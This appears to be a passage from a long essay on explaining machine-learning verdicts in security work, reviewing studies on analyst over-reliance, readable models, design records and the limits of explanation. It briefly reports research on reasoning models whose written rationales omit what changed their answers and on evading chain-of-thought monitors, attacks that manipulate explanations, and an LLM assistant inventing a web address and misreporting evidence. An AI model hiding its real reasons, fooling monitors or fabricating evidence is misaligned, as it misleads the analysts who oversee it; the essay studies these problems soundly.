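Chen and colleagues used this design in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), adding six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Both models are now old and the questions weren't about security, so these rates shouldn't be applied to a current assistant. They do show that a rationale can omit what changed the answer often enough to make testing for this worthwhile.

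Later in 2025, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, by Emmons and colleagues, distinguished written reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer from written reasoning that only justifies the answer. They found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when the task required written working. A step-by-step decoding of a hidden script therefore deserves more confidence than a paragraph justifying a one-word verdict, and an analyst can check the decoding herself.

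### Explanations can be manipulated

All of these checks become harder if someone wants the explanation to be wrong. Warnecke and colleagues describe published attacks that alter an input so that the model misclassifies it while the explanation looks unchanged, and others that change the explanation but not the classification. Someone who controls the model can also make it behave differently on the artificial variants that LIME and SHAP use, which hides how it classifies real cases.

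Attacks on explanations need access to parts of the system, and many were first developed for images, where tiny changes go unnoticed. A similar change to program code may break the program. Warnecke and colleagues therefore considered the threat hard to assess, but they rated none of the six explanation methods as robust. El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested how explanations held up when attackers tried to fool the classifier, and left attacks on the explanations themselves for future work.

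At a border desk, the model's supplier could have a reason to manipulate the explanation. An agency that suspects a risk score depends on nationality shouldn't rely only on the supplier's SHAP charts. It can also submit realistic travel records that differ only in nationality and compare the scores. Those records would be much harder for the model to distinguish from real travellers' records than the artificial inputs used to compute SHAP values.

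## What analysts do with explanations and confidence figures

Analysts don't benefit from explanations they never open, and an explanation can lead them to accept a wrong verdict. Researchers have studied both problems, usually with few participants and almost always in network defence.

### A deployment where analysts rarely looked

In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022) added an explanation display to a malware classifier that a security team already used. The study came from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. The team's eleven analysts took turns deciding which alerts needed deeper investigation, and promoted those to "events". For each flagged PDF or macro, the display ranked the ten most influential features by SHAP value, with red bars for features that pointed towards malware and green bars for those that pointed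 away from it.

The logs covered 36 days with an older display and 43 days with the new one. The classifier raised 2,834 alerts in that time, and the analysts promoted 17 of them. They opened the explanation for 2 of the 9 alerts they promoted in the first period and 2 of the 8 in the second. They don't seem to have had much use for either display. One more click in the second period would have raised its share from 25% to 38%, so we can't tell whether the new display was more attractive than the old one.

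Nyre-Yu and colleagues also report that the explanations didn't make analysts' decisions more accurate, but the study was far too small to detect an improvement, since analysts opened an explanation for only four events. The logs recorded whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not whether they were right, and the researchers left out the 2,817 alerts that nobody promoted, where any missed attacks would be. Analysts agreed with the classifier on 15 of the 16 events for which it gave a definite verdict, and they hadn't opened an explanation for 12 of those 15.

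Part of the problem was that analysts made their decisions in the incident tracking system, while the explanation was in a collapsed menu in a separate scanning program. Some had also missed the training session. But a better location might not have helped much, because the classifier was one of several detectors that often contradicted each other, and analysts could learn what a file did faster by examining it than by working out why one detector had reacted.

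### Analysts and model maintainers

Nyre-Yu and colleagues then interviewed three maintainers, who trained and monitored the models, and found them more interested in the display than the analysts had been. Maintainers look for wrong predictions, decide what the right answer was, and add useful cases to the training data, so they have a reason to ask why the model reacted as it did.

All three said it lacked a confidence figure. It also listed only ten of several hundred features, so a reader couldn't tell whether the evidence for malware outweighed the evidence against it narrowly or by a wide margin. Suggested improvements included totals for the evidence on each side, definitions for obscure feature names such as "pdf text keyword view", and a link from each feature to whatever had triggered it. For the invoice, such a link would take the analyst straight to the script.

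The interviews also showed that the main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, even though the analysts nearly always agreed with the model. If maintainers use the analysts' decisions as labels, some of the model's mistakes that analysts accepted could end up in the training data.

Three people at one organisation can't represent maintainers in general, but a larger interview study found a similar gap. In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 security practitioners, from front-line analysts to managers, and showed them four kinds of explanation: important features, a confidence figure, similar examples, and the history of the flagged object. The practitioners thought existing methods could help someone check the model, but they also wanted context for the event, such as its connection to earlier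 events, to decide what to do next. In terms of the four questions about the invoice, they had an explanation of what the decision depended on but still needed to know what was true of the case.

Practitioners didn't find rule-based tools strictly easier to interpret than machine learning. A rule can be complex, and the analyst who has to understand it is often not the person who wrote it. Most practitioners considered misclassification, rather than difficulty of use, the main obstacle to adopting machine-learning tools, and false positives were their biggest complaint.

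Some of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed worried that explanations would overload or mislead analysts. The researchers recorded opinions, not decisions, so the interviews can't show how often this happens. They also recruited nobody from mainland China or the European Economic Area because of privacy laws.

### Experiments with different displays

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of explaining an AI recommendation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students with a security background each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each display. One display showed confidence with bars and colours, and another gave written reasons in two or three sentences. A third, the counterfactual display, stated what would have changed the recommendation, sometimes with sliders for trying other values. The fourth,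 a hybrid, showed a confidence bar and let people open written reasons below it.

| Display | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

The hybrid and the counterfactual display did significantly better than the other two. They differed from each other by about four decisions out of 96, which was not significant. Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices tended to trust them too much.

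Every condition included an explanation, so we can't tell whether any display was better than a bare recommendation. The results also don't separate correct recommendations from wrong ones. A display could raise overall accuracy by persuading people to accept good advice more often, without making them better at noticing bad advice. Rajhans calls the changed answers "justified", but the study counted every change people made after reading an explanation, in either direction. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. People spent under 22 seconds on an alert, far less than most real investigations take.

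ContextBuddy is an assistant that learns which kinds of information, such as packet counts or the content of network traffic, helped with earlier alerts. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, trained it on simulated analysts and tested it on 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each person classified four alerts in each of three conditions:

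- With every feature on the screen, they got 65.4% right.
- With only the features that the assistant selected, they got 86.5% right.
- When they could add to or change the selection, they got 65.4% right.

The screen showed evidence for and against each type of event and recommended none of them.

Participants got 34 of 52 decisions right with every feature on the screen and 45 of 52 with the assistant's selection. Of the 11 extra correct answers, 7 came from recognising a harmless event that the system had wrongly classed as an attack. Each set of four alerts included one such event. Nobody recognised it with every feature on the screen, 7 of the 13 did with the assistant's selection, and nobody did in the third condition.

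This is one of the few results about people noticing a wrong output, but it can't be credited to explanation alone. The assistant changed both which features people saw and how those features were explained. Participants reported using explanations about as much in the first condition as in the second, so explanations were probably available in both. The third condition always came last, so tiredness may account for some of its poor result.

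In this test, average trust in the explanations was 5.23 when the screen showed every feature and 4.95 when it showed the selection that produced much better decisions. The difference is small, but it is a reason not to judge a display by how much people say they trust it. Rajhans calls a similar trust score "trust calibration", although a higher score shows only more trust, not trust in the right recommendations.

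### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance, which psychologists often call automation bias, means accepting an output when it is wrong. Under-reliance, often called algorithm aversion, means rejecting an output when it is right. To measure them, researchers need some outputs they know are wrong and a comparison with people who judge the same cases without help.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports an experiment with 167 professional security analysts. Each sorted 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing (messages that try to trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware). One group of 56 saw the verdicts of a Microsoft AI agent and could open a file with its reasons. A control group of 52 got no AI help. The rest saw the emails in the order the agent had chosen, without knowing an agent was involved.

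The agent had judged all of the original emails correctly, so Bono introduced errors. Each queue contained one harmless email marked "malicious" and one malicious email marked "not malicious", with plausible reasons given for each wrong verdict. The table gives the share of analysts whose answer matched the agent's verdict, including analysts who could not see that verdict.

| Agent's verdict | Saw the verdict | Control group |
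|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious, wrong | 46% | 17% |

The last row shows clear over-reliance. Analysts who saw the false "not malicious" verdict missed the attack almost three times as often as the control group. Neither difference for "malicious" verdicts was statistically significant, and Bono concludes that analysts don't accept those verdicts uncritically. But each person saw only one false "malicious" verdict, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −13 to +25 percentage points.

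The third row is the useful side of the same behaviour, because agreeing with the agent also saved people from many false alarms. Each queue had 19 correct "not malicious" verdicts and one wrong one, so for the average analyst the effect of seeing them was:

fewer false alarms: 19 × 0.21 ≈ 4

more missed attacks: 1 × 0.29 ≈ 0.3

That is about 14 false alarms avoided for each extra missed attack. This tradeoff would be worthwhile if missing an attack were twice as bad as blocking a harmless file, as in the invoice example, but not for a team that considers a missed attack 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

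The trial has other weaknesses. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The analysts who saw verdicts were shown the emails the agent had judged "malicious" first, while the control group saw emails in random order, so the order may have contributed to the differences. Verdicts and reasons were shown together, so the trial can't show whether the reasons increased or reduced over-reliance.

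Even so, Bono's study weakens the explanation that much automation bias comes from people with no incentive to check. Bono's analysts were professionals doing a familiar task, and their pay depended partly on accuracy. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this explanation may be right. It lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies with experts doing realistic work found weak evidence of bias or none.

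Training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants identified a target in a hypothetical military task, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias.

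Cadets learn about AI and high-stakes decisions, but they also differ from the public in nationality, motivation and how they came to be at West Point. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove the training made the difference.

They also describe a disaster caused by under-reliance. In their account, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Teaching people to distrust a system would therefore not be enough.

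When a system is more accurate, its remaining errors can be harder to catch, because analysts see few wrong verdicts and get little practice at finding them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

### Assistants that investigate and write reports

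Language-model assistants change what the analyst has to check, because they collect evidence and draft a report as well as giving a verdict. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant the researchers built for a university's security operations centre, where two of them worked as analysts. The assistant searched logs, looked up suspicious addresses and identified the device involved, but couldn't change any system. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets (records of alerts to investigate), and three of them handled 100 of those.

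Analysts kept at least part of the assistant's text on 91% of the tickets, its verdict on 67% and its recommendation on 69%. They usually removed a recommendation without rewriting the investigation behind it. Nearly all their changes favoured less action or a less severe verdict. They removed 34 proposed actions and never added one, and they made the verdict more severe on only two tickets, both of which the assistant had called uncertain. The reported counts also imply that they accepted all 38 of its "benign" verdicts.

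Analysts at the university never overruled a "not malicious" verdict, which is worrying because Bono's trial found the most over-reliance on verdicts of that kind. The analysts may have been right every time they accepted a verdict, but nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study can't show how many of the accepted verdicts were wrong.

On one ticket, the assistant listed a suspicious web address that it had invented. The address appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where it had come from. Banstola and colleagues take the discovery as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but one case is weak evidence. Analysts sent the assistant a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

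Analysts used the assistant much more after Banstola and colleagues added screenshots of the pages it had looked up. Before that, analysts didn't want to rely on written search results, even correct ones, because they couldn't tell correct results from invented ones without repeating the search. They handled about 1% of the centre's tickets with the assistant in the first four weeks and 48% in the last four, and one analyst eventually said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Only three of the 108 tickets date from before the screenshots, and the assistant changed in other ways too, so the before-and-after comparison isn't controlled.

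Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. Of five risks, the interviewees rated over-reliance highest overall, above invented output. They blamed tiredness, time pressure and growing familiarity, among other things. One manager said that when a model works well, people use it until "they skip the review, because it's easier". A few interviewees admitted that they, too, didn't always check a model's output.

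Many of the practitioners wanted reasons and sources to check an answer. Others doubted these would help, because citations can be unreliable and a model can give plausible reasoning for a wrong conclusion. These are opinions, and Thurner and colleagues had put over-reliance on the list themselves. They suggest testing the point with junior and senior analysts under time pressure, while varying the reasons, citations and confidence figures.

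The practitioners expected people with less expertise to rely too much on the model, which fits Rajhans's finding about novices and written reasons. But in Bono's trial, analysts with at most a year of experience caught somewhat more malicious emails than their seniors. Bono suggests that juniors spend more of their working day on reported phishing. Recent practice at a task may therefore matter more than seniority.

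### How to show confidence

The maintainers at Sandia wanted a confidence figure, but people in Rajhans's experiment did worst when that was all they were given. In that condition, 42% said they glanced at the display and rarely inspected the details. Rajhans also warns that "high risk" and "low risk" labels lead people to accept or reject a recommendation too early. That may be true, but the experiment didn't test it, because it deliberately left such labels out.

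An accurate figure can also encourage over-reliance. Bono told analysts that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct about 95% of the time, which was true of the queue they were about to see. An analyst who believes this has good reason to check those verdicts less carefully, and will then miss more of the 5% that are wrong. The figure is an average, like the 9% for the invoice, so it doesn't show which verdicts are wrong.

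A warning about the specific case could be more useful. Rajhans suggests messages such as "Training data did not include this device type", which give the analyst a reason why this output might be wrong. The checks for unfamiliar cases described earlier could produce such warnings, but none of these studies tested whether analysts act on them.

The university analysts did act on the assistant's uncertain verdicts, closing 26 of the 40 as benign. Fifteen of those 26 involved the same kind of alert, about software that opens a tunnel into a private network. The assistant lacked the information that students at this university often run such software, and its uncertainty left the decision to analysts who knew this. On 26 tickets, however, analysts deleted the stated uncertainty before filing the report, so a later reader would see a firmer verdict than the assistant had given.

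For the invoice, a display could replace the 0.99 with "about 9 in 100 alerts with this score were malicious" and add a warning if the file is unlike the training data. Singh and colleagues recommend studying such frequencies because other research suggests that they help people judge when to trust a system. This display and the cost-based one that Chowdhury and Tanvir proposed still need to be tested with real analysts.

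### Which designs make people question a wrong output

The best-supported option is to have people judge the case before they see the verdict. Bono's control group, which never saw the agent's verdict, missed far fewer of the attacks that the agent had wrongly called harmless. This comparison doesn't directly test showing the verdict afterwards, and some people might change their answer to match it. Singh and colleagues cite research in which delaying a recommendation reduced over-reliance but could make experienced analysts ignore good advice.

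Independent judgement also takes work and produces false alarms. The control group wrongly called 35% of the correctly cleared emails malicious. Microsoft's product avoids the work by closing every email that the agent considers harmless. Bono argues that analysts add little by reviewing these emails because they usually agree with the agent, but they agree partly because they have seen its verdict. A team could close most of these emails automatically and give analysts a random sample with the verdicts hidden. The analysts would catch only some of the agent's errors in the sample, but the team could use their results to estimate how many attacks the agent misses.

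Evidence that an analyst can check quickly is probably the next best choice. At the university, screenshots let analysts confirm that a search had happened, but not that it was relevant. On one ticket, the assistant looked up a malware sample that the alert mentioned only as background and reported it as though it had been found on the computer. A screenshot of that search would have been genuine, so the analyst also needs to see what connects each piece of evidence to the case.

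Counterfactuals and hybrid displays are promising because people made more correct decisions with them, but Rajhans's results don't show whether people rejected more of the wrong recommendations. A shorter, better-chosen set of features helped some of Singh and colleagues' participants recognise a false alarm, but the participants were beginners and each saw only one false alarm per condition. Written reasons alone have the weakest support, so an analyst who gets nothing else should ask for the evidence behind them before closing the alert.

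## Whether a decision can be fully explained

An analyst who distrusts a list of features or a paragraph of written reasons may ask for the full explanation instead. People use that phrase for three different things. For the invoice, they would be:

- **A trace:** every step of the calculation that led from the file to the alert.
- **A readable rule:** a statement of how the model decides, short enough for a person to apply to the invoice and get the model's answer.
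- **A design record:** an account of why people trained, labelled and thresholded the model as they did.

Engineers can trace every step of any classifier's decision if they have kept the model and the file, but the trace is of little use to an analyst. If a classifier has 500 decision trees and each applies six yes-or-no tests to an invoice, the trace would contain 3,000 tests. At five seconds each, an analyst would need about four hours to check them, and would learn only that the arithmetic was right.

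The first toy classifier shows how a readable rule differs from a design record. Its rule gives a file 2 points for a script, 1 for a network call, and 1 for a missing signature, and sets off an alert at 3 points. If the team hires more analysts and so lowers the threshold to 2, the result is the second toy classifier. A file with only a script, which has 2 points, now sets off an alert. The readable rule shows that the file reached the threshold, but only the design record shows that the threshold fell because the team grew.

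### Complete and partial explanation

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the philosopher Carl Hempel called an explanation complete if the statement it is meant to explain follows from it, and partial if only something weaker follows. One of his examples was a slip of the pen by Freud, who wrote "October" in a September date and attributed the slip to his wish that a patient due in October had already come. Even if Freud was right, the wish implies only that he would make some slip expressing it, not this particular one.

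The explanation "The script raised the invoice's score" is partial in the same way. It implies that the score was higher than it would have been without the script, but not that the score reached 0.99 or passed the threshold.

Whether an explanation is complete depends on what it is supposed to explain. For the first toy classifier, "the file has a script and calls the network, and the classifier flags every such file" completely explains the alert, but it leaves out that the classifier also flags files that have a script and no signature. An explanation can therefore meet Hempel's standard without including everything the decision depended on. An analyst should say whether she wants an explanation of the alert, the exact score, or the choice of threshold.

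Hempel also thought that nobody could completely explain a concrete event, because it has infinitely many aspects. Design records have a similar problem. Joyce and colleagues had reasons for requiring five antivirus votes, and there were reasons behind those reasons. A design record can be complete only in the sense that it answers every question on an agreed list.

### The case for a readable rule

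Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build interpretable models from the start instead of trying to explain uninterpretable ones afterwards. Her examples come mainly from criminal justice and medicine rather than network defence.

Rudin's central argument is that a post-hoc explanation can't match the model everywhere. If it did, it would be identical to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when. Even an explanation that closely imitates the model may use different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to scores from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may depend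 on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

Rudin's argument is sound for imitations of a whole model. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026), for example, uses a method called TRUSTEE to build small decision trees that imitate malware classifiers. An analyst who reads such a tree still has to ask whether it agrees with the classifier about her file. But Rudin goes too far in concluding that "Explanations must be wrong". An explanation of one decision can leave things out and still be exactly true, as the toy classifier's sufficient reasons are.

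Rudin also has practical arguments for readable rules. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. With a readable rule, they could see what was missing. The mail analyst has the same difficulty. She should add what she learns from the order book, which isn't among the features, but if she also adds the script, she may count it twice.

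Complicated inputs cause mistakes too. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. If clerks have an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

To build a readable model, engineers can search for the rule list that minimises:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. A program called CORELS used this approach on data from Broward County, Florida, and found the best list in under a minute. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

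Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, but she limits the claim mostly to structured data with naturally meaningful features. There is little direct evidence from security. Kolicic and colleagues compared ordinary and additive models on about 11,000 web addresses, some of them used for phishing. An additive model computes:

total = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₃₀(x₃₀)

Here b is a constant and each f is a curve for one of the 30 features, so an analyst can look up exactly what each feature added. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen phishing address scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one.

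| Type of model | Ordinary | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.978 | 0.969 |
| Gaussian process | 0.955 | 0.952 |

The additive network put 3.1% of such pairs in the wrong order, compared with 2.2% for the ordinary one. Kolicic and colleagues think the gain in readability is worth this small loss of accuracy. They may be right, but the AUC averages over all thresholds, and a mail system needs a very low false-alarm rate. Two models with nearly the same AUC can catch very different shares of malware at such a low rate.

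*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) claims more generally that explainable boosting machines, a modern kind of additive model, are about as accurate as leading unreadable models. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the opposite view, that models become harder to understand as they become more powerful. It also observes that most processed network traffic ends up in tables, which meets half of Rudin's condition.

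The other requirement, meaningful features, is harder to meet. An analyst can understand "The address doesn't use HTTPS", but many of the 696 numbers that describe the invoice mean nothing to her. An additive model could show her exactly how much the frequency of one byte value added to the total, but she would then have a shorter trace of the calculation rather than a rule she could understand.

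Rudin proposes banning unreadable models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces an unreadable model to report how accurate readable ones are. This would suit security better because so few comparisons exist. A team buying a malware detector could ask for the catch rate of the best readable model at the same false-alarm rate.

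### The case for a design record

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody had reasons for deciding that it was fit for a purpose. People can understand a system through its goals and construction, or by measuring its inputs, outputs and effects. Publishing the source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it. Kroll would instead ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how they know that the system meets the requirements in practice.

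For the invoice, an analyst might ask:

- Why did the engineers require five votes for a malicious label?
- Why did they leave out files that only two or three products flagged?
- Who decided that a 1% false-alarm rate was acceptable?
- Did anyone try a readable model?

The 500 trees don't contain the answers.

Kroll takes safety-critical engineering as a model. Aircraft designers start from properties that must always hold, for example that a pilot's control moves the right part of the wing. They then write an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended. A border agency could similarly require its supplier to demonstrate that changing only a traveller's nationality never changes the score.

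Kroll regards opacity as a choice when a company applies a learning method to data without considering what the result should capture, and calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice. This seems right about responsibility, but it doesn't make the model easier to understand. Nobody chose to make Warnecke and colleagues' PDF detector rely on the number of US letter-sized boxes. A design record could show that nobody had checked the training collection for such patterns, but finding this one took explanations of individual decisions. Kroll accepts that the two approaches can support each other.

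A design record doesn't get longer when engineers add more trees to a model, so the model's complexity is no objection to using one. But the record is hard to obtain, and Kroll concedes that the people who need this information for a review generally don't have it. The user whose alert record gave a threshold of 0.58 but no reason for it was in this position. Even a perfect design record wouldn't explain why a particular invoice triggered an alert and the previous one didn't.

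### Whether the model needs to be explained at all

In *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, Robbins (2021) objects that calls for explainable AI require explanations because AI is used, when the requirement should depend on the decision, whoever or whatever makes it. If an algorithm flags a mole as possibly cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it was right, so nobody needs its reasons. Placing someone on a terrorism watch list does need an explanation, because the algorithm may have relied on the person's religion or on something irrelevant, and no comparable test can show whether it was right.

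A trace wouldn't help with the watch list, because the person responsible for the decision needs considerations that she can accept or reject. Robbins compares a trace to a technical description of how AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, picks its moves. The description shows how the program reached a move but gives no reason to think the move was good.

But Robbins argues that someone can check the considerations behind a decision only if she already knows which ones are acceptable. If she knows that, engineers can write them as explicit rules, and nobody needs machine learning. If an explanation reveals a useful consideration that people had missed, they can investigate it and add it to the rules. He concludes that machine learning shouldn't make decisions that require an explanation.

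The catch is weaker than it looks, because recognising a bad reason is easier than listing all the good ones. In one of his examples, an algorithm puts someone on the list partly for liking *The Godfather*. An officer could reject that reason immediately without being able to list every acceptable reason in advance, let alone say how much each should count. With CORELS, engineers can also learn rules from data that a person can inspect one by one. The catch is therefore more of a problem for unreadable models than for machine learning in general.

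The biopsy argument also has a gap, because a mole that the algorithm passes as harmless gets no biopsy. Similarly, an analyst can run a flagged invoice on an isolated machine, but nobody runs the invoices that the classifier let through. To find the classifier's mistakes among these, the team has to test a sample of them, which again doesn't require an explanation of the classifier's decisions.

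The objection therefore largely succeeds for the mail desk, because the analyst can investigate the invoice without any of the three kinds of full explanation. At the border desk, a readable rule is still necessary, as is the part of the design record that justifies each ground for suspicion, because no test can establish a traveller's intentions.

### What outputs alone can establish

Suppose the supplier provides no explanation, and the analyst can only submit files and see which ones set off an alert. Liu and Lorini (2022), in *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems*, treat a black box as a set of possible classifiers that all fit what she has learned so far. She knows something about the real classifier only if it is true of every classifier in the set.

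Files with three yes-or-no properties come in 2³ = 8 kinds. A classifier can give either answer for each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible classifiers. The analyst submits five files:

| Script | Network call | Unsigned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Alert |
| Yes | Yes | No | Alert |
| Yes | No | Yes | Alert |
| No | Yes | No | No alert |
| No | No | No | No alert |

Each result halves the number of possibilities, so 256/2⁵ = 8 classifiers remain. Both toy classifiers are among them.

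The analyst wants to explain the alert for the first file, which has all three properties. She knows that a script and a network call together guarantee an alert, because she has tested both kinds of file that have them. But a sufficient reason can't contain anything unnecessary, and she hasn't tested a file with only a script. In four of the eight possible classifiers, such a file sets off an alert, so the script alone is a sufficient reason and the network call is unnecessary. In the other four it doesn't, so the script needs the network call or something else. Each possible classifier has a sufficient reason for the alert, but no sufficient reason holds in all eight, so the analyst has no explanation.

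Testing one more file, containing only a script, would give the analyst a correct explanation that no further test can overturn. If the file passes, four classifiers remain possible, and in all of them the script and the network call together are a sufficient reason. If it sets off an alert, the script alone is a sufficient reason. In either case, she still wouldn't know which of the remaining classifiers she is dealing with.

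Knowing something about the model's form can also rule out some classifiers. If the maintainer guarantees that adding a suspicious property never cancels an alert, only six of the original eight classifiers remain possible, though they still share no explanation.

Liu and Lorini give a similar example about a conference that selects papers by four criteria: significance, originality, clarity and anonymity. An author knows that the system accepts papers that meet all four, rejects any that aren't anonymous, and never rejects a paper that meets all the criteria an accepted paper meets plus others. Only 19 of the 65,536 possible classifiers fit these three facts. If the system accepts her paper, which is significant, original and anonymous but unclear, she still can't explain why, because originality may have mattered in one classifier and significance in another. She does know that breaking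 anonymity is enough for rejection.

There are 696 features, so an analyst could never confirm a guarantee by testing every possible input. She can refute one much more easily. For example, a single file that contains a script but raises no alert shows that scripts alone don't guarantee an alert.

Outputs can therefore identify a rule only in very small cases or with help from the maintainer. Even then, they can't establish a trace, because a short rule list and a neural network can give the same answer for all eight kinds of file. Outputs also don't show why anyone chose the rule.

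### Equally accurate models that disagree

Suppose two classifiers each get 950 out of 1,000 test files right. They could agree on every file, if they make the same 50 mistakes, or disagree on 100, if their mistakes don't overlap. The invoice could be one of those 100. When equally accurate models give different answers like this, researchers call it model multiplicity. Two models can also agree about a file for different reasons.

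COMPAS and CORELS show how different equally accurate models can be. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, while CORELS uses only age, sex and prior offences. CORELS predicts that every 19-year-old man will be arrested, even if he has no record. COMPAS might rate the same man as low risk. Rudin compares the two tools' overall error rates, which don't show how often the tools disagree about the same person.

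Direct evidence from security is scarce. *Beyond the Wrapper* reports that feature attributions for malware classifiers can vary with the random values used to start training. This could mean that retrained models rely on different features or that the explanation methods are unstable.

A trace or a readable rule can still be accurate despite multiplicity, because it describes the model in use. But neither explains why the agency used this model instead of an equally accurate one that would have let the traveller through. The design record should give that reason when it answers Kroll's questions about rejected alternatives, and the reason may be a random starting value. An agency could run doubtful cases through several equally accurate models and give the score less weight if they disagree.

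Multiplicity also helps Rudin's case. The more equally accurate models there are, the better the chance that one of them is readable.

### Secrecy

If a rule is readable, attackers can read it too. An attacker who knew the first toy classifier's points would know that a signed file with a script and no network call gets 2 points and passes. Rudin doubts that secrecy is generally a good defence against this. She thinks a system that people can game was probably badly designed, and that improving a credit score, for example, should mean becoming more creditworthy.

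This reply works when the features are part of what the system is looking for. But signing a malicious file doesn't make it less malicious. In Kolicic and colleagues' test, the lack of HTTPS was one of the two features that were most often the largest contributors to a phishing verdict, and a phisher can add HTTPS and continue phishing. A rule based on something the attack requires would be much safer to publish.

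Keeping a malware detector's rule secret probably protects it less than its maker would like. An attacker who buys a copy can keep altering a file until it passes, without ever learning the rule. A secret rule for screening travelers at a border is harder to discover, because each attempt requires a ticket and risks arrest. Unfortunately, the people affected by border decisions are also the ones who most need an explanation.

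But an explanation can exist even when secrecy limits who can see it. According to Rudin, COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it. The owner treats it as a trade secret, which protects profits rather than the public. Robbins argues that the explanation should go to the person using the system, who has to accept or overrule its output, and not necessarily to the person the output is about. An agency could therefore show the rule to its analysts and outside inspectors and, as far as the law allows, keep it from travellers.

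A trace is the worst of the three to publish, because it shows attackers every cut-off and is of little use to other readers. Much of a design record can be public: the system's purpose, the kinds of data it uses, where the labels came from, its error rates, and who approved it. Kroll cites a precedent in American privacy law, which requires agencies to disclose the existence and scope of certain record systems but not their detailed workings.

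## The argument that every account is partial

In *Doubt and the Algorithm*, the political geographer Amoore argues that neither people nor machines can give a complete account of a decision, so responsibility has to begin from incomplete accounts. On this view, even if a border agency gave its analysts the model's rule, the trace of every calculation and the whole design record, the account would still be partial. In *Cloud Ethics*, Amoore (2020) made this argument part of a wider theory of how algorithms affect ethics and politics.

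Amoore means more by "partial" than an analyst would. The analyst's note about the invoice's script is partial because the analyst lacks information that someone could in principle provide. Amoore thinks no amount of information would complete the account.

### How doubt drops out of a decision

A neural network reduces a huge number of weighted paths to a single number, and the agency acts on it. Other weights, labels or thresholds might have given the same traveller a different result, but these alternatives are no longer visible and the decision appears beyond doubt.

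In Amoore's account, designers don't ignore uncertainty but turn it into probabilities, which is how the model learns. The chance to argue about the choices behind the output is then lost, such as how sensitive the model should be and how many false alarms are acceptable for each missed case. She thinks these choices come from a mixture of designers, front-line officers, mathematical models, training data and the classifier itself, so no identifiable person makes them.

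She therefore thinks pointing out errors is not enough. If officers wrongly detain a traveller, engineers can use the case to adjust the next model. And because the output measures how closely a case resembles the training data, it can be wrong about a person even when it measures that resemblance correctly.

Her evidence from the border comes from interviews with the designers who tuned their networks until the risk scores approached a target. She noticed that algorithm designers were confident of finding a "good enough" model but doubted that anyone could ever properly clean or label messy data such as social media posts.

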